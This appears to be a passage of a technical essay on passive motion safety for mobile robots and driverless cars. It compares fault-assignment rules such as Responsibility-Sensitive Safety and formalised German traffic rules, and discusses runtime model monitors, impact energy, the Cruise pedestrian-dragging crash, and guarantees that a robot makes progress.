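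Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 metres per second and a person is walking 1 metre behind it at the same speed. The robot brakes at 4.9 metres per second squared, for no good reason, and stops after 0.31 seconds. The person takes 1 second to react but reaches the robot after 0.82 seconds. The robot has been stationary for half a second by then, so it meets the criterion for passive motion safety. But the person made no decision between the braking and the contact, so the robot's decision to brake was the last one before contact. One can still blame the person for walking too close, but that judgement depends on the following distance, not on the robot's speed at contact.

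The criterion gives an even stranger result if the person is only 0.2 metres behind. They touch the robot after 0.29 seconds, while it is still rolling at 0.1 metres per second. The robot has therefore broken its guarantee, even though it braked exactly as before and the person followed more carelessly.

In another case, the robot stops across the exit of a building, and somebody who hurries out falls over it. If the robot had stopped 2 metres to the side, nobody would have fallen. Although the person acted last, and freely, their act doesn't break the chain of causation, because anyone who leaves an object in front of an exit should expect people to come out.

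Finally, suppose somebody pushes a bystander into a stopped robot. The only person who acted freely is the one who pushed, and that person never touched the robot. Neither the robot's operator nor the bystander is to blame, but a criterion based only on the two parties in the collision can easily suggest that one of them is.

These four collisions all satisfy passive safety because the robot's speed is zero in each, even though the robot caused one by braking and helped cause another by where it chose to stop. A rule that distinguishes them has to depend on what the robot did before it stopped, where it stopped, and what the other party could still do.

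### Answering only for what the robot can see

Mitsch and colleagues propose passive orientation safety, under which a robot is responsible for obstacles within its field of view, and an obstacle that comes from outside it must avoid the robot. In their example, an obstacle is close behind a moving robot. Passive safety may force the robot to stop because the distance check ignores direction, although curving away from the obstacle would be more sensible. Stopping may clear the robot of fault, but it makes a collision with someone approaching from behind more likely.

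The formal condition is

$$v\neq0\ \rightarrow\ \Big(D>0\ \vee\ \big(\textit{Visible}\le0\ \wedge\ |\beta|<\gamma\big)\Big).$$

$\textit{Visible}$ is zero or less if the obstacle was out of view when the robot chose its current curve. The angle $\gamma$ is the width of the field of view, and $\beta$ is how far the robot has turned along the curve since then. So whenever the robot is moving, either it is not touching the obstacle, or the obstacle came from outside its view while the robot stayed inside the area it had seen.

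The comparison of $\beta$ with $\gamma$ comes from the geometry of a circle. When a robot has turned through an angle $\beta$ on a circular path, its position lies at an angle of $\beta/2$ from its original heading. The edge of its original view is at $\gamma/2$ from that heading, so the robot crosses the edge exactly when $\beta=\gamma$.

The robot's controller applies the usual distance check only to obstacles it can see. In return, it must be able to stop before its curve leaves the area it has seen:

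$$\gamma\,|r|>\frac{v^2}{2b}+\left(1+\frac{A}{b}\right)\left(\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon v\right),$$

where $r$ is the radius of the curve. The right-hand side is the distance for static safety, which is 0.60 metres for the robot at walking pace. If it sees 180 degrees, it may take any curve with a radius above 0.19 metres. If it sees only 60 degrees, the radius must be above 0.58 metres. The condition limits only the angle, so it treats the sensors as if they had unlimited range.

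Mitsch and colleagues proved in KeYmaera that their controller satisfies this condition. But the condition is weaker than passive safety, because it allows the robot to be moving when something hits it from behind. It also assigns fault according to what each party could see, which can leave nobody responsible. For example, two robots that drive side by side and see only a narrow strip ahead may collide when their paths cross, and each will have come from outside the other's view. Mitsch and colleagues point out that this cannot happen if everyone sees 180 degrees to the front. They recommend the condition for places such as marked lanes, where others can easily tell where a robot is going and what it can see.

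On a pavement, the rule perversely makes a robot with poorer sensors responsible for fewer people, though it also requires the robot to take gentler curves. The condition applies only to a moving robot, so under it, as under passive safety, the stationary robot is not at fault in any of the four collisions.

### Safe distances and proper responses

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) assigns fault by conduct instead of speed. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is an attempt to express the legal duty of reasonable care mathematically. The paper rejects the rule that whoever hits from behind is responsible, because a car ahead may roll backwards down a hill into the car behind it.

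RSS starts from a safe distance. If a car at speed $v_r$ follows another at speed $v_f$, the minimum is

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho+\frac{a_{acc}\,\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v_r+a_{acc}\,\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

The car behind may accelerate at up to $a_{acc}$ during its reaction time $\rho$ and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The last term is the distance in which the car ahead stops if it brakes at $b_{\max}$, the hardest braking that others have to expect from it. If both cars drive at 25 metres per second, $\rho$ is 1 second, and $a_{acc}$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 59.8 metres. Without a limit on the leader's braking it would be 98.9 metres, because the follower would have to assume that the car ahead could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that keeping this longer distance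 would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set the limits.

The situation becomes dangerous when the distance falls below the minimum, and each car must then make a proper response. The follower must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder after its reaction time, and the leader must not brake harder than $b_{\max}$. A similar rule covers cars that are side by side and moving towards each other. An agent is responsible for a collision if it did not make the proper response. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* assigns responsibility in the same way.

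RSS gives a more detailed answer than passive safety for the robot that brakes sharply. The follower is responsible if it was closer than the safe distance and failed to respond. The robot is responsible if it braked harder than $b_{\max}$ or had just cut in, even though it was stationary at contact. But because the limit concerns only how hard the robot brakes, a robot that brakes just within it for no reason is not at fault under the model.

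RSS is also stricter than passive safety about a robot that has already stopped. It requires anybody who can avoid a collision without causing another to do so. If a car approaches a stopped robot without braking and the robot could safely roll out of its path, the robot must move under RSS but may stay where it is under passive safety.

In other situations, a robot that violates passive safety is not at fault under RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian who has a red light and steps onto a crossing when an approaching car is already too close to stop. The car is still moving when it hits the pedestrian, but it is not responsible. In another example, a pedestrian runs along a residential street at 10 kilometres per hour. If a car enters the runner's path far enough ahead and the runner carries on into it, the runner is responsible. The paper sets this distance at roughly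 15 metres, although a runner with the reaction time and braking it assumes would stop in about 5.

Even under this model, it is not always clear who is responsible. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The follower, which could not see that vehicle, hits it. The follower is not responsible, because it was allowed to assume that the car in front would keep its own safe distance. The car that swerved behaved badly, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues find it unclear whether they can blame a car that was not in the collision. The bystander whom somebody pushes into a robot raises the same problem. Taken literally, the model would make the bystander responsible for not responding properly and leave out the person who pushed them.

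Checking who responded properly is also harder than reading a speed from a log. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) adds delays to the model and finds that the moment from which a car's behavior is judged can then differ between the two cars. It is also unclear whether every collision has such a moment.

### Traffic rules against needless braking

Traffic law already regulates where people stop and why they brake. *Highly Automated Driving on Highways based on Legal Safety* (Vanholme, 2012) describes a driving system based on the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. The system uses the convention's rules to predict what other drivers will do and to choose its own path. It assumes worst-case vehicles in any space it cannot see. If everybody obeys the rules, no accidents should happen on a motorway, and if somebody breaks them, defensive driving should still prevent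 most accidents.

Two of these rules apply directly to a robot that stops. A driver should brake only for safety or to comply with another rule, and a driver who has to stop for safety should use the emergency lane if possible. Vanholme leaves open who should pay if such a car is in an accident, and notes that traffic law applies to human drivers, not to the design of machines. Whether a car followed the rules may not determine whether its maker is liable.

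German law puts a duty on both cars in a rear-end collision. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) quotes the rule that drivers must generally keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if it brakes suddenly. The same paragraph of the law restricts when the vehicle ahead may brake. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turned both duties into formulas that a computer can check on a recording. Their rule against unnecessary braking works as follows:

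- With no vehicle ahead in its lane, a car must not brake harder than 2 metres per second squared.
- Behind another vehicle, at a safe distance, it must not brake more than 2 metres per second squared harder than that vehicle does.
- If it is closer than the safe distance, it may brake as hard as it needs to.

(The printed formula joins its conditions with "if … then" where it needs "and". Read literally, it would find every car that is not braking guilty of unnecessary braking.)

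This rule identifies needless braking that RSS permits. But it counts only vehicles as a reason to brake, so a car that brakes hard for a child on an otherwise empty road would violate it.

A second formula forbids standing still on the carriageway, the hard shoulder or a ramp, unless the car is in congestion or behind a standing vehicle. Many of REFINE's safe stops on the motorway would break this rule, although they satisfy passive safety. Vanholme's stop on the emergency lane would also break it, because the formula has no exception for emergencies. The rules would need such an exception before anyone could use them to judge a fail-safe manoeuvre.

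Maierhofer and colleagues checked recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each several seconds long and mostly from German motorways. About 95 per cent of the vehicles obeyed the rule on braking, but only 63 per cent kept a safe distance from the vehicles ahead. The required distance was short, about 9 metres with both cars at 25 metres per second, because it assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds.

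This result weakens the defence that a robot's designer is not responsible for a follower's carelessness. If more than a third of drivers follow too closely, the designer of a robot that brakes hard without cause can foresee that somebody will often be too close behind. The follower is still at fault, but the designer may be too, and a rule that assigns fault to only one party does not allow for this.

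The rules give different verdicts on the four collisions:

| Collision | Passive safety | Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Traffic rules on braking and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist hits a robot parked for an hour | Robot excused | Robot excused, unless it could have moved clear | Depends on whether the robot may stand there |
| Robot brakes sharply in front of a follower | Robot excused | Robot at fault if it braked harder than the limit or had cut in | Robot at fault if it had no reason to brake; follower at fault if too close |
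| Robot stops across an exit | Robot excused | Robot excused if the other party had room to stop | Robot at fault if the rules forbid stopping there |
| Somebody pushes a bystander into the robot | Robot excused | Bystander at fault, taken literally | Depends on whether the robot may stand there |

### Building fault into a planner

The choice of rule also changes how a planner behaves before any collision. A planner that assumes other road users obey traffic law has smaller reachable sets to avoid but, as *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) explains, can guarantee only that it would not be at fault in a collision. Most planners of this kind use simple rules, such as the direction of traffic and the safe distance, because human traffic rules are harder to formalise than they seem.

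*Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) describes another way to divide responsibility, using an example in which one car merges onto a motorway in front of another. The calculation limits how hard the car already in the lane can steer, brake or accelerate, because it should not have to do as much to avoid a collision. The merging car keeps its full control but has a lower top speed. These limits noticeably change which states count as unsafe. A planner for a delivery robot could similarly assume that people on a pavement will do little to avoid the robot, which would then have to do more to avoid them.

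Vaskov, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *Not-at-Fault Driving in Traffic*, still judged safety by whether the car was at fault, but improved the planner. Their method, RTD-Interval, computes where the car could be during whole intervals of time, so it doesn't need RTD-D's time buffer. In simulations that included left turns across busy junctions, it planned faster and less cautiously than RTD-D and had no at-fault collisions. A controller that followed the centre of the road was unsafe on its own.

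The definition of fault matters most in a left turn across traffic, which is also a hard test for a planner. Under RTD-D's definition, a car that stops halfway through the turn and blocks an oncoming lane is not at fault if somebody hits it, though it very likely would be under the traffic rules for human drivers. The count of zero at-fault collisions would leave out such a crash.

### Cars that other drivers hit from behind

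Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo, the largest US driverless taxi operator, reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light in 24 of these rear-end crashes and moving in 13. The review concludes that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of the 78 crashes.

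In the 24 crashes at signs and lights, it is easy to accept that the car was not at fault, because the law required it to stop and drivers behind it should have expected it to. This is a better reason to excuse the car than the fact that it was stationary. Under passive safety, the car would be equally excused if it had stopped in the middle of a clear road.

Conversely, a robot can violate passive safety without being at fault. All 13 crashes into a moving Waymo would count as violations, but a driver who runs into the back of a car that is moving normally is usually at fault.

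Driverless cars may have a high share of crashes from behind only because they have fewer crashes of other kinds. Suppose human drivers have 10 crashes over some distance, 3 of them from behind, and a driverless car has 4 over the same distance, also with 3 from behind. The share is 30 per cent for human drivers and 75 per cent for the driverless car, although both are hit from behind equally often. To find out whether driverless cars make such crashes more likely, one needs the number per mile and a comparison with human drivers in the same places.

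*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles without a driver and 11 types of crash. According to ScienceBlog, Waymos were significantly less likely than human drivers to hit others from behind, but in Phoenix they were hit from behind slightly more often than human drivers were. The crash rate alone can't explain this increase. It might come from how the cars brake, or from where and when they drive, since a taxi that spends more time on busy streets gives others more chances to hit it.

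Counts also depend on which crashes qualify. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined 736 crashes on public roads in which a car's automation was engaged, and estimated that only 22 per cent were serious enough for a police report. Waymo's cars were in 89 of those, including 64 in which the car had no driver. These 64 occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of roughly 1.3 crashes per million miles, regardless of who caused them. Waymo had reached 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, so its records should now contain enough collisions from behind for a closer study.

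Such a study would need data on the speed of both vehicles in the seconds before each collision, the gap between them, how hard the car in front braked and what it was braking for. Researchers could then apply the rule of Maierhofer and colleagues to each case and compare how often driverless cars and human drivers brake without cause. In the German recordings, about 5 per cent of vehicles braked without cause over a few seconds of driving. A comparable measurement for driverless cars would help to show whether their braking contributes to the collisions.

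## Assumptions behind the guarantee, and harm it does not limit

A proof of passive motion safety applies to a real robot only while the robot and its surroundings behave as the model assumes. A robot that meets the guarantee can still be in a collision that seriously injures somebody, because the guarantee covers only the robot's own speed.

### What must be true

The proofs for mobile robots share five assumptions:

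- No obstacle moves faster than the assumed maximum.
- The brakes always deliver at least the assumed deceleration.
- The sensors detect every obstacle within the required range.
- The robot never takes longer than the assumed time to make its next decision.
- The robot starts in a safe state, such as at rest.

The walking-pace robot from the earlier example drives at 1 metre per second and is allowed to accelerate when the nearest person is more than 1.70 metres away. If somebody 1.71 metres ahead walks straight at it at 1 metre per second, and every assumption holds, the robot can accelerate for one more cycle and still stop with just under a centimetre to spare. The table shows the effect of changing one fact at a time.

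| False assumption | What happens | Robot's speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle speed | A cyclist approaches at 5 m/s instead of a walker at 1 m/s | 0.81 m/s |
| Braking | A wet floor halves the robot's braking | 0.61 m/s |
| Detection | The sensors miss the person | 1 m/s or more |
| Delay | The program hangs for 0.5 s while the robot accelerates | 1.25 m/s |
| Starting state | The program takes over from a human driver when the person is only 1 m away | 0.41 m/s |

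In the cyclist's case, the robot accelerates to 1.05 metres per second during the cycle and covers 0.05 metres, while the cyclist covers 0.25. That leaves 1.41 metres between them when the robot starts to brake. They meet after $t$ seconds, where

$$1.05\,t-\tfrac{1}{2}t^2+5\,t=1.41,$$

which gives 0.24 seconds. The robot needed 1.05 seconds to stop, so it has barely slowed. It would have had to keep 6.10 metres clear to stop in time.

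The designer could assume a maximum obstacle speed of 5 metres per second, but the robot would then be very slow. In a corridor with the nearest obstacle 1.25 metres away, it could reach only 0.14 metres per second instead of 0.77. Designers therefore have a practical reason to assume a low maximum. Too low a value also makes the sensing horizon too short. Among cyclists moving at 5 metres per second, the electric vehicle would need a horizon of 30.2 metres instead of 19.7.

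If the program hangs, the robot keeps carrying out its last command, which was to accelerate. This causes the fastest impact in the table, except perhaps when the robot fails to detect a person. A separate timer that applies the brakes whenever the program misses its deadline would limit the damage.

Missed detections are harder to fix, because no safety distance protects a person the program hasn't detected. The growing discs cover space outside the sensors' view, but not a person in space that the sensors wrongly register as empty. Kim (2017), in *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots*, gives the example of somebody lying on the floor in the blind spot of a robot's camera. Mitsch and colleagues include a version of their formula for a sensor that sometimes fails, which adds a margin to the required distance, but the designer still has to know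 how large that margin should be.

### Monitors that check the model while the robot drives

A robot can check some of these assumptions as it moves. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, developed a method that generates a runtime monitor from a model that a theorem prover has already shown to be safe. The monitor compares two successive sets of measurements and checks whether the model could have produced the second from the first:

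$$\langle\alpha\rangle\,(x=x^+).$$

Here $\alpha$ is one cycle of the model, $x$ starts with the earlier measurements, and $x^+$ stands for the later ones. The formula means that at least one run of the model ends in the state the robot has just measured. According to *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), if the formula holds and the earlier state met the safety proof's assumptions, the proof also covers the new state.

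Solving differential equations during every cycle would take too long, so the theorem prover turns the condition into arithmetic in advance. For the passively safe robot, this arithmetic checks that no obstacle's measured speed exceeds the maximum and that the controller has chosen one of the actions the model allows: braking fully, staying at rest, or following a new curve with enough distance.

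The monitor can also detect problems that no sensor measures directly. If the robot brakes from 1 metre per second, its speed after 0.05 seconds should be at most 0.95 metres per second. If an accurate sensor reads 0.98, the brakes are delivering only 0.4 metres per second squared, perhaps because the wheels are slipping. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to inexact sensors and to actuators that don't exactly follow the controller's commands.

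When a check fails, the monitor replaces the controller's command with a fail-safe action, such as braking. Whether this preserves the guarantee depends on why the check failed. If the controller issued a bad command, the monitor can discard it before it has any physical effect, because the monitor sits between the controller and the motors. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the robot stays safe in this case.

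When the physical world departs from the model, however, the monitor can detect this only after it has happened. The corresponding theorem covers a fallback that acts from the moment the departure began, but a real robot can act only after the monitor detects it. If the cyclist is 10 metres away when the monitor detects the excessive speed, the robot brakes at once and stops with 4.5 metres to spare. If the cyclist comes out from behind a van 3 metres away, the robot also brakes at once but is still moving at 0.48 metres per second when they collide, because braking from 1 metre per second would have needed 5.5 metres.

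The robot therefore stops in time only if it kept enough distance before the alarm, and it chose that distance using the false assumption. In the 2016 paper, Mitsch and Platzer write that once the system leaves its model, "all bets are off". They can still prove a fallback safe if the designer knows a limit on how far reality may depart from the model, because the robot can then keep an extra margin. Without such a limit, stopping is only the best available attempt to reduce the danger, and if the monitor has detected weak brakes, the robot must still use them to stop.

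*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) suggests improving the model as one response. But *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor's validity also depends on whatever converts physical events into the quantities it checks. If a neural network fails to report a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from both sets of measurements the monitor compares, so the monitor detects nothing wrong.

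### How much stopping reduces an impact

Mitsch and colleagues justify passive safety partly on the ground that a stopped robot keeps the impact small. How small depends on the other party's speed. If a robot of mass $m_r$ and a person of mass $m_p$ collide head-on, the energy available to injure the person or damage the robot is at most

$$E=\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_r m_p}{m_r+m_p}\,v_{rel}^2,$$

where $v_{rel}$ is the speed at which they approach each other. Stopping removes the robot's contribution to this speed but leaves the person's.

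| The other party | Relative speed squared, robot moving at 1 m/s | Relative speed squared, robot stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches from the front at 1 m/s | 4 | 1 |
| Approaches from the front at 3 m/s | 16 | 9 |
| Catches up from behind at 3 m/s | 4 | 9 |

If a 40-kilogram robot stops before an 80-kilogram person walks into it at 1 metre per second, the energy falls from 53 to 13 joules. If the person runs into it at 3 metres per second, the energy falls only from 213 to 120 joules. A runner who hits a stationary robot may therefore suffer a much harder blow than a walker who hits one that failed to stop.

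The last row shows that stopping can make a collision worse. If somebody runs into a robot that is driving away from them, the robot's movement softens the impact, and stopping more than doubles the collision energy.

The cyclist who approached at 5 metres per second (18 kilometres per hour) hit the robot at a relative speed of 5.81 metres per second. If the robot had stopped in time, the collision energy would have been a worthwhile 26 per cent lower, but the cyclist would still have hit a solid object at 5 metres per second. The energy limits for robot arms don't cover this case either.

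Sometimes a robot could reduce harm by moving into a collision. Kim's dissertation also describes a robot that estimates the probability that a moving object, such as a cart, will hit a person who hasn't noticed it. If the probability is high enough, the robot puts part of its upper body in the way. A contact during that movement would count as a failure under passive safety, although the robot prevented a worse collision.

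### Tests with a motionless robot

In *Full-Body Collision Detection and Reaction with Omnidirectional Mobile Platforms*, Kim, Llado and Sentis (2015) measured what happens when something runs into a stationary robot. Their robot, Trikey, weighs 40 kilograms and has three wheels that let it drive in any direction. Sensors in the drive train measure the torque on each wheel. The robot detects a push anywhere on its body, including on the wheels, by comparing these measurements with the readings expected when nothing is touching it.

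After contact, it is harder for a stationary robot to choose which way to move than for a moving one, which can usually back away along the path it came by. The robot Trikey has to estimate the direction of the push from its wheel torques. In tests with a steady push, this estimate was wrong by at most 12 degrees. Trikey also underestimated the force by up to 45 per cent, which Kim and colleagues attribute to friction in the mechanism.

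For the collision tests, a 9.08-kilogram dummy on a slide hit the motionless robot at 0.5 metres per second. The mass was similar to that of a dummy leg used in car safety tests. Kim and colleagues fitted the dummy with three different bumpers:

| Bumper | Time until the robot detected the contact |
|---|---|
| Thin, hard plastic | 45 ms |
| Foam with a spring | 95 ms |
| Foam with a spring and a magnetic latch | 85 ms |

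The soft bumpers delayed detection because the force built up more slowly, but they reduced the peak torque on the wheels by about 20 per cent. The magnetic latch holds the spring until the force is large enough to release it, which makes the start of contact easier to detect.

Once it detected a contact, Trikey retreated. Its controller made it move as if it were a much lighter object:

$$M\ddot{x}+B\dot{x}=F,$$

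where $F$ is the estimated push, $\ddot{x}$ and $\dot{x}$ are the robot's acceleration and speed, $M$ is a chosen mass of 2 kilograms and $B$ is a chosen resistance to motion. Kim and colleagues set $B$ so that the robot would move about half a metre away. They wanted a low $M$ for a fast reaction, but with a lower value the robot accelerated so hard that it tipped over. Even at 2 kilograms, its front wheel lifted off the floor in the test with the hard bumper, which held up the retreat for about 50 milliseconds.

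With the magnetic bumper, the force peaked 140 milliseconds after the first touch and 55 milliseconds after the robot detected the contact. A soft surface can therefore give a stationary robot time to start moving away before the force peaks.

Kim and colleagues also drove the robot at 0.22 metres per second into a resting dummy of 13.62 kilograms. The robot detected the contact after 105 milliseconds, and the peak wheel torque was about twice as high as in the tests where the robot was stationary and had soft bumpers. This suggests that stopping before impact is worthwhile, but the tests used different speeds and masses, and wheel torque is not the same as force on the dummy.

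The tests do not show how badly a person would be hurt. The dummy moved at 0.5 metres per second, half the speed of a slow walk, so it had a quarter of the kinetic energy of a person of the same mass walking slowly. Kim and colleagues did not compare the forces with injury limits and left the dangerous case of a person against a wall for later work.

### What the robot does after contact

Passive safety does not specify what a robot should do after somebody touches it. The formal condition only excludes movement during contact, so Trikey's retreat would violate it even if the retreat freed somebody's foot. However, before retreating, a robot must check that nobody is behind it and that the person it touched is not underneath it.

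A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how serious a wrong response can be. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. A technical analysis for an investigation commissioned by Cruise found that the taxi struck her at 18.6 miles per hour (8.3 metres per second), according to Smart Cities Dive. Because the taxi was moving when it first hit her, the collision did not satisfy passive safety.

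The taxi then stopped. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* that Cruise filed with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, describes this as an "initial stop" before the taxi tried to pull over. As it did so, it moved at up to 7.7 miles per hour (3.4 metres per second) and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the taxi had several ways to avoid the first impact, which Cruise called unavoidable, but could not recognise that the other car was about to hit a pedestrian in the next lane. A passively safe planner might also have failed, because someone thrown by a car can move much faster than the maximum speed a planner would normally assume for pedestrians.

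The dragging had a different cause. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the consultancy Exponent found the taxi had misidentified the woman's location, the part of the vehicle that hit her and the vehicle's own location. The software treated the collision as a side impact, after which pulling over would normally have been reasonable. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that pulling over was meant to bring the taxi to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a state in which a vehicle with a problem poses as little danger as possible.

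If the taxi had been stationary at the first impact, it would have satisfied passive safety when the woman hit it, but it could still have lost track of her, driven off and dragged her. A planner would have ruled out the second movement only if the software had detected that she was there. One of the taxi's cameras had part of her legs in view, but the software did not detect that the taxi was dragging her.

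Cruise recalled the software, which affected 950 vehicles according to NHTSA, because it could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that the taxi should have waited for a remote operator's confirmation before moving. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, so such a rule might well have worked.

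Whether a robot should retreat after a collision, as Trikey does, or wait depends on where the person is. Retreating helps a person whom the robot is pressing against a wall, but it can injure a person under the wheels. A heavy vehicle that has lost track of somebody it hit should wait by default, because it can do far more damage by moving than by standing still for another minute. But somebody must then be available to find out quickly whether the person is trapped.

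### Machines that cannot simply stop

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot be passively safe in flight, but it can circle. At 50 metres per second and a turn rate of 3 degrees per second, it completes a circle with a radius of 955 metres in 2 minutes.

Mitsch and Platzer use a simple model of this manoeuvre, in which two aircraft fly at the same constant speed and one of them, the intruder, keeps to a straight line. The other aircraft is controlled, and may fly straight or enter a circle only if the intruder's position and direction meet the condition for that action. The circle has a radius of 1 in the model's units, and the condition for entering it implies that the intruder's line passes more than 2 units from the centre. The controlled aircraft can then circle until its fuel runs out without coming within 1 unit of the intruder.

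This guarantee is stronger than passive safety because it rules out the collision, but it assumes that the intruder does not turn. If the intruder turns, a monitor can detect the departure from the model, but the aircraft has no safe state equivalent to a standstill.

Kim and colleagues note that humanoids, Segways and robots that balance on a ball have to move in the direction of a push or they fall over. Such a robot can be nearly still when somebody bumps into it, but it cannot be guaranteed to stay still. If it fell, it could injure the person more than a small step would. A designer therefore has to reserve space for that step as well as for stopping.

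Stopping in fast traffic may be dangerous. If two cars are travelling one behind the other at 25 metres per second and the front car stops, the rear car hits it at 25 metres per second unless its driver reacts. If the front car had slowed only to 15 metres per second, they would collide at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, with 16 per cent as much energy.

As an alternative to stopping, Michaux and colleagues mention requiring each plan to end in an invariant set. This is a set of states that the robot never has to leave. For every state $s$ in the set $S$, there is a control $u$ that keeps the next state $s'$ in the set, whatever permitted action $d$ the others take:

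$$\forall s\in S\ \ \exists u\ \ \forall d:\quad s'\in S.$$

If $S$ contains no collision states, a robot that reaches it can stay safe indefinitely. The proof for planners then works as before, with $S$ in place of the standstill.

Circling is one example. Another is a car on a motorway, which could end its plan by following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. As long as that vehicle never brakes harder than the assumed limit and nobody cuts in, the car behind can always brake in time, so it can keep following without having to stop in a live lane.

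These sets need stronger assumptions about other people than a stop does, and those assumptions must hold for as long as the robot remains in the set. The robot also needs working equipment. A car that has lost its forward sensors can't keep a safe following distance, so its best final state may still be a standstill, preferably in the emergency lane.

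## Guaranteeing that the robot still gets somewhere

A robot that never moves satisfies passive motion safety, because it is at rest in every collision. But a robot that never moves is useless, so designers also need some assurance that their robot will make progress.

Passive safety is a safety property, which means that something bad never happens, in this case contact while the robot is moving. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, such as the robot reaching the kitchen. A finite recording can prove that a robot broke a safety property but not that it broke a liveness property, because the robot might still arrive later.

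Mitsch and colleagues point out that safety and liveness, which here means reaching the goal, are each easy to guarantee alone. A robot is safe if it never moves, and it can achieve liveness by driving at full speed towards its goal and ignoring every obstacle. The two conflict because any rule that makes the robot stop may also prevent it from arriving. The proof of passive safety allows obstacles to move in any way up to their top speed $V$, so an obstacle could block the robot's path, wait for it to plan a new one and then block that too. A proof of progress therefore needs extra assumptions about how the obstacles behave.

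### Reaching a waypoint

Mitsch and colleagues start with a robot alone on a straight line. It has to stop within a distance $\Delta_g$ of a waypoint, so its goal region is $2\Delta_g$ long. Near the region, the robot keeps to an approach speed $V_g$. If it enters the region just after making a decision, it may drive on for one more control cycle $\varepsilon$ before it brakes at $b$. The region must be long enough for both:

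$$V_g\,\varepsilon+\frac{V_g^2}{2b}<2\Delta_g.$$

The robot at walking pace decides every 0.05 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. If it approaches at 1 metre per second, it needs a goal region longer than 0.55 metres. To stop within a region 0.2 metres long, such as a charging dock, it must approach at no more than 0.58 metres per second.

Under this condition, the theorem guarantees that at least one run of the model enters the region and that no run overshoots it. The proof of entry uses a variant, which counts down with each cycle, instead of an invariant. If the robot can reach the region in $n$ more cycles, it has a choice that leaves it $n-1$ cycles away.

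The theorem shows that the robot can reach its goal, which is weaker than showing that it will. The model always allows the robot to brake or stay at rest, so a run in which it never sets off is also valid.

### Crossing an intersection

The next theorem adds one obstacle, moving along a straight road that crosses the robot's. The robot may go first if it would clear the crossing in time even with the obstacle accelerating as hard as it can. It may keep driving and pass behind the obstacle if the obstacle, even at its slowest permitted speed, would clear the crossing before the robot arrives. Otherwise the robot follows the rules for passive safety, which may mean waiting.

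An obstacle that stopped on the crossing could make the robot wait forever, so Mitsch and colleagues assume that the obstacle always moves at no less than some minimum speed $V_{min}$. Their proof of progress therefore needs a lower limit on other people's speed in addition to the upper limit needed for passive safety. The lower limit is harder to justify, because people often stop to talk or look at their phones. If somebody does so on the crossing, the robot stays safe but is no longer guaranteed to get across.

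### What a deadline adds

To prove that the robot will arrive, Mitsch and colleagues take away its freedom to stop for no reason and set a deadline. On the way to a waypoint, it must now accelerate fully whenever it can do so without reaching the goal region too fast. If it starts at speed $v$ and at distance $d$ from the region, every run ends with the robot at rest inside the region within any time $T$ that satisfies

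$$T>\frac{V_g-v}{A}+\frac{d}{V_g}+\frac{V_g}{b}+\varepsilon.$$

The terms allow for speeding up to $V_g$ at acceleration $A$, covering the distance, braking, and reacting to the deadline. Starting from rest 10 metres away, the robot at walking pace can meet any deadline longer than 12.05 seconds with an approach speed of 1 metre per second. At the charging dock's limit of 0.58 metres per second, it can meet any deadline longer than about 18.5 seconds.

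At the intersection, the deadline must also include the wait. A person who is 6 metres from the crossing and never walks slower than 0.5 metres per second will have passed within 12 seconds. If the robot is then at rest 2 metres from the crossing, it needs up to 2.05 seconds to reach it, so a deadline of 14.05 seconds is enough. As the person's minimum speed $V_{min}$ approaches zero, the necessary deadline grows without limit. The robot can accelerate as soon as the person has passed because, in the model, people never turn back.

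A deadline also makes progress testable. An engineer can add a second requirement to the signal temporal logic formula for passive safety:

$$F_{[0,T]}\big(\text{the robot is at its goal}\big).$$

A robot that stays parked away from its goal satisfies the original formula but fails this requirement.

The intersection theorems cover only one obstacle. In a busy corridor, somebody may always be in the robot's way, even if every person keeps moving and never turns back.

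### The freezing-robot problem

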